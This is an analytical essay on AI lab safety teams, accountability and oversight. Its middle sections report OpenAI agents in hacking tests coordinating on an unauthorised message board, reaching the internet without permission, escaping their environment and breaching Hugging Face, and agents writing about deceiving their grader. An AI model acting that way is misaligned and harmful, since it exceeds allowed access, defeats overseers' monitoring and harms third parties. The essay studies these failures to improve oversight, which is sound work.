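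In a farewell post written as his specialist team was closing, Brundage said that AI companies don't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, partly because their private interests differ from society's. He did not suggest that safety teams had made anyone careless. He still encouraged people to work at OpenAI, provided they "take seriously the fact that their actions and statements contribute to the culture", which was an appeal to all staff to feel responsible.

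AGI Readiness mostly worked on policy, so closing it probably made little difference to how engineers checked training runs. Closing Mission Alignment probably made little difference either. That team had seven employees when OpenAI moved them to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It promoted the company's mission, while Superalignment worked on how to control advanced AI, so a simple count of closed safety teams would miss a real difference between them, even though TNW called Mission Alignment Superalignment's successor.

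Superalignment didn't control the pace of releases either. Meyer reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, while Superalignment still existed. Testing new products was not that team's main job, but a lab can evidently have a famous safety team and still rush its safety tests.

OpenAI's merger of July 2026 was more likely to affect ordinary engineers. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had overseen work on model behaviour, the rules for rewarding models in training, and tests for dangerous abilities, all of which capability researchers deal with. OpenAI made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety, with the safety teams reporting to her, and named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. The company's leaders said they wanted safety work to influence decisions earlier.

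One executive was now accountable for both safety and progress, much as Schuett proposed for research labs. But critics cited by TNW said that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when they depended on the programmes they were checking.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut the Preparedness team at the end of July and gave responsibility for biological risks and for hacking to different senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's summary, nobody appeared to have lost their job.

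OpenAI denied this. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) states that the only change was that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had left after about five months in the job. TNW reported that Scandinaro had moved to work on self-improving AI. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

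Despite OpenAI's denial, its account and TNW's both describe senior specialists who each look after one kind of risk. The accounts differ over whether those specialists still form a team. TNW's original article warned that no single team would see all the risks together, and OpenAI's reply implies that Jain would. Whether Jain's oversight is enough depends on whether Jain can stop a release that Glaese, who also runs research, wants to go ahead.

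Somebody at OpenAI could still slow a model down, as the company did in early August after finding that its next model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, as TNW pointed out. Outsiders therefore don't know who would have to explain the next such decision if it turned out to be wrong.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

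Staff at Anthropic have also complained. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote to colleagues about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but didn't say exactly why he was leaving (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Another Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both struggling to balance safety research against building models that would win customers before the companies went public.

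By November, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the AI race first, according to an Axios story cited in NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Since the complaints were similar at both companies, OpenAI's reorganisations can't fully explain its staff's unhappiness.

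Two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in the same week as Sharma. Entrepreneur treated their departures as further signs of tension over safety, but founders leave companies for many reasons. xAI's staffing is more useful evidence, because Olson counted almost no safety workers there, making it the closest of the counted labs to one with no safety team. If specialists make other researchers careless, xAI's builders should test their own work more thoroughly than OpenAI's do, whereas defenders of safety teams would expect much of that testing not to happen at xAI.

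Olson also counted safety workers at Google DeepMind, but that count doesn't show who can stop a training run. Meta's clearest case is still the 2020 breakup of Facebook's Civic Integrity unit, which concerned a social network rather than AI models.

### Who saw the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models carried out long tasks on their own as agents, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report detailed enough to trace who noticed what.

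| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call response staff, after an automatic alert | Agents in a hacking test using a message board and moving into the internal network | The test did not need to stop |
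| 5–6 July | Incident responders, after an internal service failed | Somebody or something had taken control of the service | Take it offline, rebuild it and restrict access |
| 19–20 July | Responders, after another alert | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Stop the tests |

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The breach came more than six weeks after the internal team had first seen something wrong, and two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

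OpenAI doesn't identify the team that noticed the behaviour in May, or say whether its members told anyone. They may have been capability researchers who assumed security staff already knew, or specialists who reported it to a manager who did nothing. Only the first case would support the critics of safety teams.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice a problem. On 8 May, during a training run, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, one that depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a way to finish the task and tried to get onto the internet. Checking that a training task can be done is a small job that belongs to whoever builds the task. OpenAI doesn't say who built this one or whether anybody checked it.

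The decision on 27 June is easier to interpret, because the people who made it were responsible for responding to incidents. They investigated the alert, traced it to the hacking test, found that the agents were using a message board, and advised that the test could go on. They had accepted a duty to keep watch and misjudged what they found, so the decision doesn't fit the usual story in which everyone waits for somebody else to act.

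What happened next fits that explanation a little better. In early July, about a week after on-call staff found the message board, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or see how much it mattered.

OpenAI says the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it could take expertise from alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). If so, responsibility was unclear even among the specialists. Schuett had warned of something similar when he advised companies against adding a separate team for AI risk alongside their existing risk staff. OpenAI has since promised to clarify which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

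### Whether the researchers could have noticed

The researchers who ran the hacking tests seem to have known less than the on-call staff. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers to what the agents were doing, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning for some time, but mostly when employees used the models for coding and not in research runs.

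When OpenAI reviewed past runs, it found that agents had written openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the system that graded them, and that cheating had increased during training. It also calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An engineer who regularly read samples of the agents' reasoning might therefore have noticed the problem before the breach.

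But that is easier to say in hindsight. The research groups METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages. OpenAI searched millions of records using tools it had improved since the incident, and it had a good idea of what to look for. A person reading 20 samples a week could easily have found nothing.

It would also be useful to know why the researchers weren't looking. They may have thought the security staff were handling it, been too busy, or never been told to read the reasoning. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of early warnings to a separate review. METR and Redwood can't answer this either. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what people knew in May and June is OpenAI's own.

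The July merger came too late to explain why nobody stopped the agents in May or June. So did the disputed change to Preparedness, which followed the breach. At the time of the first warnings, OpenAI had a head of safety systems, a team for catastrophic risks and staff on call for incidents. These specialists did not prevent the breach, but they may have prevented others, and nothing in the report suggests that a researcher skipped a check because of them.

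A written safety policy didn't ensure a quick response either. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have been dangerous enough for OpenAI's own rules to require a pause in developing them. Such a rule works only once somebody recognises that a model has crossed the danger threshold. On 25 July, 12 days after the breach ended, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model behind most of the attack.

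### Employees who had already complained

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions.

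These employees, like the engineers who wanted pictures of the damage to the shuttle Columbia, noticed a danger but lacked the authority to get it addressed. The newspaper's account doesn't make clear whether they worked on safety, but the executives' reply suggests that deadlines were the obstacle. Greater ownership of safety among researchers would not have helped if executives had given them all the same answer.

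Staff also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday decisions about security. A company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI took every concern seriously and had channels for raising them, but that it needed to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, includes both points. The employees spoke anonymously, and executives may have had reasons they didn't put in the emails.

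David Robinson made a broader complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in the autumn. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and said he had led the writing of the safety reports released with major products. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

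Robinson wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, Engadget, 2026) quotes Robinson as calling for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in releases of advanced models.

The call for planning directly addresses the problem of deadlines. Redundancy is riskier, because each guard in Sagan's example was less vigilant when there were more of them. OpenAI already had several layers of people in June, and the alert still led to nothing. Extra layers would help more if each had its own clear duty and didn't rely on the judgement of the layer before it.

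Robinson criticized how the whole company works and didn't blame the existence of his own team. He had been there three and a half years, longer than most of his colleagues. But like Leike and other critics from safety teams, he was less well placed to see what capability researchers did day to day.

### The three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts, which differ on most points.

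Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

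OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, but did not describe them. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company denied that it was abandoning a recent safety commitment. The three researchers had urged it to keep its promises to let outside safety assessors work inside the company and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

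OpenAI gave so little detail that outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab needs to protect sensitive information, and an employee who is careless with it can create a danger. The three researchers had just lost their jobs and had a reason to describe their own conduct favorably.

The firings could weaken other researchers' sense of ownership even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three wrote in a joint letter that talk about their dismissal was making current employees "afraid to speak". Capability researchers who see specialists lose their jobs over information they shared, without learning which rule they broke, may decide to leave worrying results alone. Fear of criticism, a milder threat than dismissal, made nurses hesitate to call a rapid response team. But the claim about employees' fear comes from the people OpenAI fired, and researchers could instead conclude that they should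 raise worries only through official channels.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Comparing how safely OpenAI behaved before and after it closed a team doesn't isolate the effect of the closure, because the company's models also became much more capable in that time. They could do more damage in 2026 than in 2024 even if every researcher took just as much care as before. On 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the breach, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Fortune.

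OpenAI also got better at finding problems. After the breach, it expanded its monitoring within weeks of reorganising its safety staff. Suppose that agents at a lab seriously misbehave 40 times every six months and that its monitoring catches a quarter of the cases. If the lab breaks up its safety team and, in the same month, improves its monitoring to catch half, the number of known cases doubles from 10 to 20, even though the agents behave no worse and nobody has become more careless.

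Reorganisations can also result from trouble rather than cause it. A lab that has just had a serious incident is more likely to rearrange its safety teams, but also to slow its work and warn its staff to be careful. If fewer incidents follow, people may credit the new structure with an improvement that came from slower, more careful work.

Staff departures also make the comparison harder to interpret. Meyer reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024, so average concern for safety across the company probably fell even if those who stayed cared as much as before.

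Comparing labs with each other has similar problems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and the Chinese summary also lists Google. OpenAI had the largest safety staff in Olson's count and the most incidents of worrying behaviour by its models, but that doesn't mean its specialists made anyone careless. A lab with more safety staff may find and disclose more incidents, and it may also run more agents or give them more freedom.

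OpenAI could learn more by using its logs to compare monthly problem reports and escalation times between research groups that work closely with safety staff and groups that seldom meet them. But the merger and the breach happened in the same month, and a breach that made headlines would probably have led researchers to report more problems whoever managed the safety teams.

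## Lab arrangements that hold capability researchers to account

A lab can keep its safety team and still make capability researchers answer for the safety of their own work, but it has to give them duties they can't hand over. OpenAI began to do some of this after the Hugging Face breach. No lab seems to have published data on whether such duties make its researchers more careful, so the evidence for most of them comes from other industries.

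| Arrangement | Does it reach individual researchers? | Basis for expecting it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety argument with outside review | Only if the builders write and sign it | Analogy with independent checks on rocket launches |
| Default to pause | Yes, if they can stop a run | Analogy with nurses who could stop a procedure |
| Shared on-call duty | Yes, during their shifts | Analogy with people who agree to watch a stranger's belongings |
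| Embedded safety staff with a separate manager | Indirectly | Analogy with NASA and banks |
| Safety in reviews and pay | Yes | Analogy with banks and software firms, where the results are unclear |
| Safety champions | One or two per team | Experiments with AI agents, and mixed evidence from software firms |
| Outside assessors | Only through interviews | Published reports on companies, but no evidence about researchers' conduct |
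| State laws | Hardly | Too new to judge |

### A safety argument the builders sign

A safety argument, or safety case, is a document that explains why a model is safe enough for a particular use and gives the evidence for each step. If the team that builds the model has to write it, the project leader needs evidence for claims such as that agents have no internet access during training. To get it, the leader has to ask the researcher who set up the run. Someone outside the team then checks the argument for flaws.

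Labs already produce documents about the safety of their models. OpenAI has agreed to show its safety case documents to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed several. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But these reports are issued in the company's name, and it isn't clear that the researchers who trained the models wrote or signed any part of them. If specialists write the safety argument, those researchers may never have to think it through.

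An outside reviewer can agree with a lab's conclusion about risk and still dispute part of its reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement is useful because a lab that recognises a threshold late will also be late with the precautions that depend on it.

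The people who write a safety argument want their model approved, and they choose the evidence. A reviewer could pick two or three claims and test them against the raw outputs before reading the team's reasoning, so that the reasoning doesn't bias the check.

### Pausing unless somebody can rule out a problem

OpenAI's plan after the breach makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people who answer may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

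Under this arrangement, the run stops if everyone waits for somebody else to act, as many witnesses to the seizure did. A researcher who wants the run to continue has to show why it should. Michigan's hospitals gave nurses a similar power to stop a doctor, though this power depended on senior doctors backing them.

The rule might not have changed the 27 June decision to let the hacking test go on. On-call staff could again decide that strange behaviour is normal in such a test and call the alert false. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as an alert about something that didn't happen, rather than something that somebody has explained. Its planned list of triggers may help by setting out which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will cover problems that employees notice as well as automatic alerts.

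False alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose the monitors page staff 100 times a month and two of the alerts are real. If staff can rule out 70 of the 98 false alarms within half an hour, the lab will pause 30 runs, 28 of them because of false alarms. Researchers who keep losing a night's work will press staff to clear alerts faster, and staff will clear some of them by guessing. A lab could guard against this by having someone recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

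The right to pause a run achieves little if the head of the project can restart it an hour later. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only days before the breach. It has promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but it doesn't name these people in its technical report. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for decisions such as how quickly to resume training the same models, and sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. OpenAI says a safety committee of the nonprofit's board independently oversees its practices, and that its remedies went through the company's usual safety reviews.

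### Putting researchers on call

Under the same plan, research staff share on-call duty with safety and security staff. A researcher who may get a call at night has a good reason to find out beforehand what the agents in a run are allowed to do. If the lab pages the people who built the run, a researcher who carelessly sets an impossible task may also have to respond when an agent tries to break out of its environment to finish it.

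OpenAI doesn't say whether the research staff it pages will be the people who built the run. Researchers from another project would be responsible for a run they didn't know well, and might defer to whoever sounds most confident.

Paging three teams at once also recreates the bystander problem, at least until the 30 minutes are up. One named person on each shift should therefore make the decision, with the others advising. Even then, researchers may treat safety as something they do one week in eight. On-call duty mostly involves responding to alerts, so the lab still needs people to look for problems that no monitor has caught.

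### Specialists on the team, with a manager elsewhere

An embedded safety specialist attends project meetings and reads the same logs as the capability researchers. If the specialist also reports to a manager outside research, the project head can't end an argument by giving the specialist a poor performance rating. The capability researchers get quick advice from someone who knows the project, and they have to answer the specialist's objections on the merits.

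OpenAI's merged structure doesn't offer this separation. An embedded specialist there might have a different immediate manager from the builders, but a serious dispute would still go to the executive who runs both research and safety. The specialist's budget should also come from outside the project, unlike the budget for NASA's safety staff.

A safety specialist embedded in a capability team for a year may start to see its deadlines as their own. Moving specialists every few months might prevent this, but they would keep losing the detailed knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile. The team's researchers may also leave every check to the specialist. A lab could limit this by having specialists ask who has read the samples, and read some themselves only after one of the researchers has done so.

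### Reviews, pay and the duty to speak up

Managers can require researchers who apply for promotion to show what they did for safety, much as Microsoft did for security. Safety staff could also contribute to promotion reviews, as Britain's banking commission proposed for risk staff. Leading AI labs say little in public about how much safety work counts towards promotion.

It's hard to choose what to reward. A bonus for having few incidents gives researchers a reason to hide them, and a bonus for reporting many problems encourages trivial reports. Rewarding researchers for finding planted faults would be fairer, because the lab knows how many there were to find. Reviewers could also assess how a researcher followed up one odd result, which takes longer but is harder to fake.

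OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks every employee to raise any safety concern that ordinary discussion hasn't resolved. The company expects managers to pass concerns on promptly. It treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, alongside fraud and harassment, so a capability researcher can get into trouble for deliberately ignoring a safety rule.

But the policy covers only dangers that somebody has already noticed, so a researcher who never reads a sample has no concern to raise and complies fully. OpenAI also handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. An investigator looks into misconduct by gathering documents and interviewing people, and the person who complained normally gets an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, compliance staff check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI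 says this check is not a formal investigation, and the staff may conclude that the decision was a proper business judgement. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the breach might have received much the same answer through this channel.

When AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, compared an earlier version of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy with those of other labs, the other labs had published less. Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies.

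### Safety champions

Leading AI labs don't seem to have publicised schemes like the security champions in software firms. A safety champion, chosen from a team's capability researchers, might keep a list of the faults the team has agreed to look for, and check that someone has looked for them before each long training run.

In the experiments with AI agents, a safety lead who could change any file helped on one of the two coding tasks. The closest equivalent for a human safety champion would be the right to hold a run until somebody has done the checks. Without that power, or the time to use it, a champion could struggle as some security champions have, and colleagues may still leave safety to them.

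### Assessors inside the building

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both arranged for outsiders to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace.

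METR's first report from inside, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Those interviews were for a study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, so they provide little evidence about whether researchers check their own work.

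Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' powers because, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI labs. METR's willingness to dispute Anthropic's threshold two months later is some evidence that it is not too close to the company, but does not address the criticism that its authority can be revoked.

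OpenAI announced four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their work covers training, evaluation and use inside the company.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests for faults such as deception. It can ask for more access and report any refusal, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. The board's safety committee will get its findings unredacted.

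OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but wrote that they didn't meet this promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The limits on conversation matter most for capability researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,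 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A researcher with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation first, especially after OpenAI fired a colleague who said the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A clear list does tell staff whom they can safely talk to, though.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that external assessors need much wider access. It pointed out that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as well as on the model. To judge those norms, assessors need to know what researchers do when nobody has asked them to check anything.

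Incident investigations are another way to find out whether a safety team weakens other researchers' ownership of safety. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders should lead or closely review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the right to interview staff. Most of METR's questions concern why the agents misbehaved and which training caused it. Investigators could also ask each researcher who worked close to the run what they saw and whose job they thought it was to respond. The answers would provide some of the direct evidence missing from the debate over safety teams.

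### State laws and the labs' own frameworks

Three US states have placed safety duties on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

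These duties fall on the company, so individual researchers don't pay the fines. A 72-hour deadline does give executives a reason to want early reports from researchers. The Illinois audits could affect researchers more directly if auditors pick individual training runs and ask who checked them. If auditors only compare the company's procedures with its published framework, most researchers may never notice the audit.

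California's law gives whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections clearly cover a safety team, but may not cover a capability researcher at a lab that has given all such work to specialists. A separate team could therefore leave capability researchers with less legal protection as well as less responsibility. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to them, and OpenAI promises all its staff that it won't retaliate if they report concerns to the state's attorney general in good faith.

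The frameworks that labs publish mostly give responsibility to people far above the researcher who changes a model's training reward. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders, oversees the framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with dangerous models went to internal councils for approval. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised these documents. A named officer is easier to question than a council, but either can approve a framework even if none of the researchers building the models know what it requires of them.

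### An agent reaches the wrong site

Suppose a researcher opens a training log on Thursday to find out why the run has slowed down. The researcher sees that an agent has downloaded a file from a public website, although the agents should have no internet access. The file looks harmless, and the run is due to finish on Monday. Nobody yet knows that the agent reached the internet by using a password that dozens of other runs share.

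| | Separate safety team | Fully embedded safety staff | Builder-owned, with independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The researcher files a ticket | The researcher tells the specialist at the next desk | The researcher tells the reviewer |
| Who decides | The head of the project, on the team's advice | The head of the project, who manages them both | The researcher pauses the run, and the reviewer approves any restart |
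| Who answers for it | Unclear | The head of the project, if anyone outside hears of it | The researcher explains the event, and the head of the project answers for the run |

With a separate team, a safety analyst opens the ticket on Friday morning. The analyst doesn't know which sites the agents may use and spends half the day finding out while the run continues. The team then recommends a pause, but the head of the project decides that one harmless file isn't worth missing Monday's deadline. If the password later lets an agent into another company's systems, the researcher can point to the ticket, the analyst can point to the recommendation, and the head of the project can say the safety team never insisted.

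The embedded specialist looks at the log within ten minutes and knows the run well enough to spot the shared password. But the specialist and the researcher both work for the head of the project, who asks them to block the website and carry on. They fix their own run by Thursday evening. The other teams that use the same password never hear about the problem, because nobody was required to report it outside the project.

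In the builder-owned version, the lab has a written rule that a researcher must pause any run in which an agent gets past a network restriction. The researcher pauses the run, and it can't restart until she explains how the agent got out, so she finds the password that afternoon. The reviewer, who doesn't report to anyone in research, warns the other teams. The run finishes two days late, and the head of the project has to explain both the delay and the fault.

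This version depends heavily on the honesty of the researcher, who has the most to lose from a pause and is the only one who has seen the log. If she decides the download was harmless and closes the file, the reviewer won't find out about it. Sending automatic alerts to both of them would make the download much harder to ignore, but the researcher might then stop opening the logs because she expects the monitor to catch anything important.
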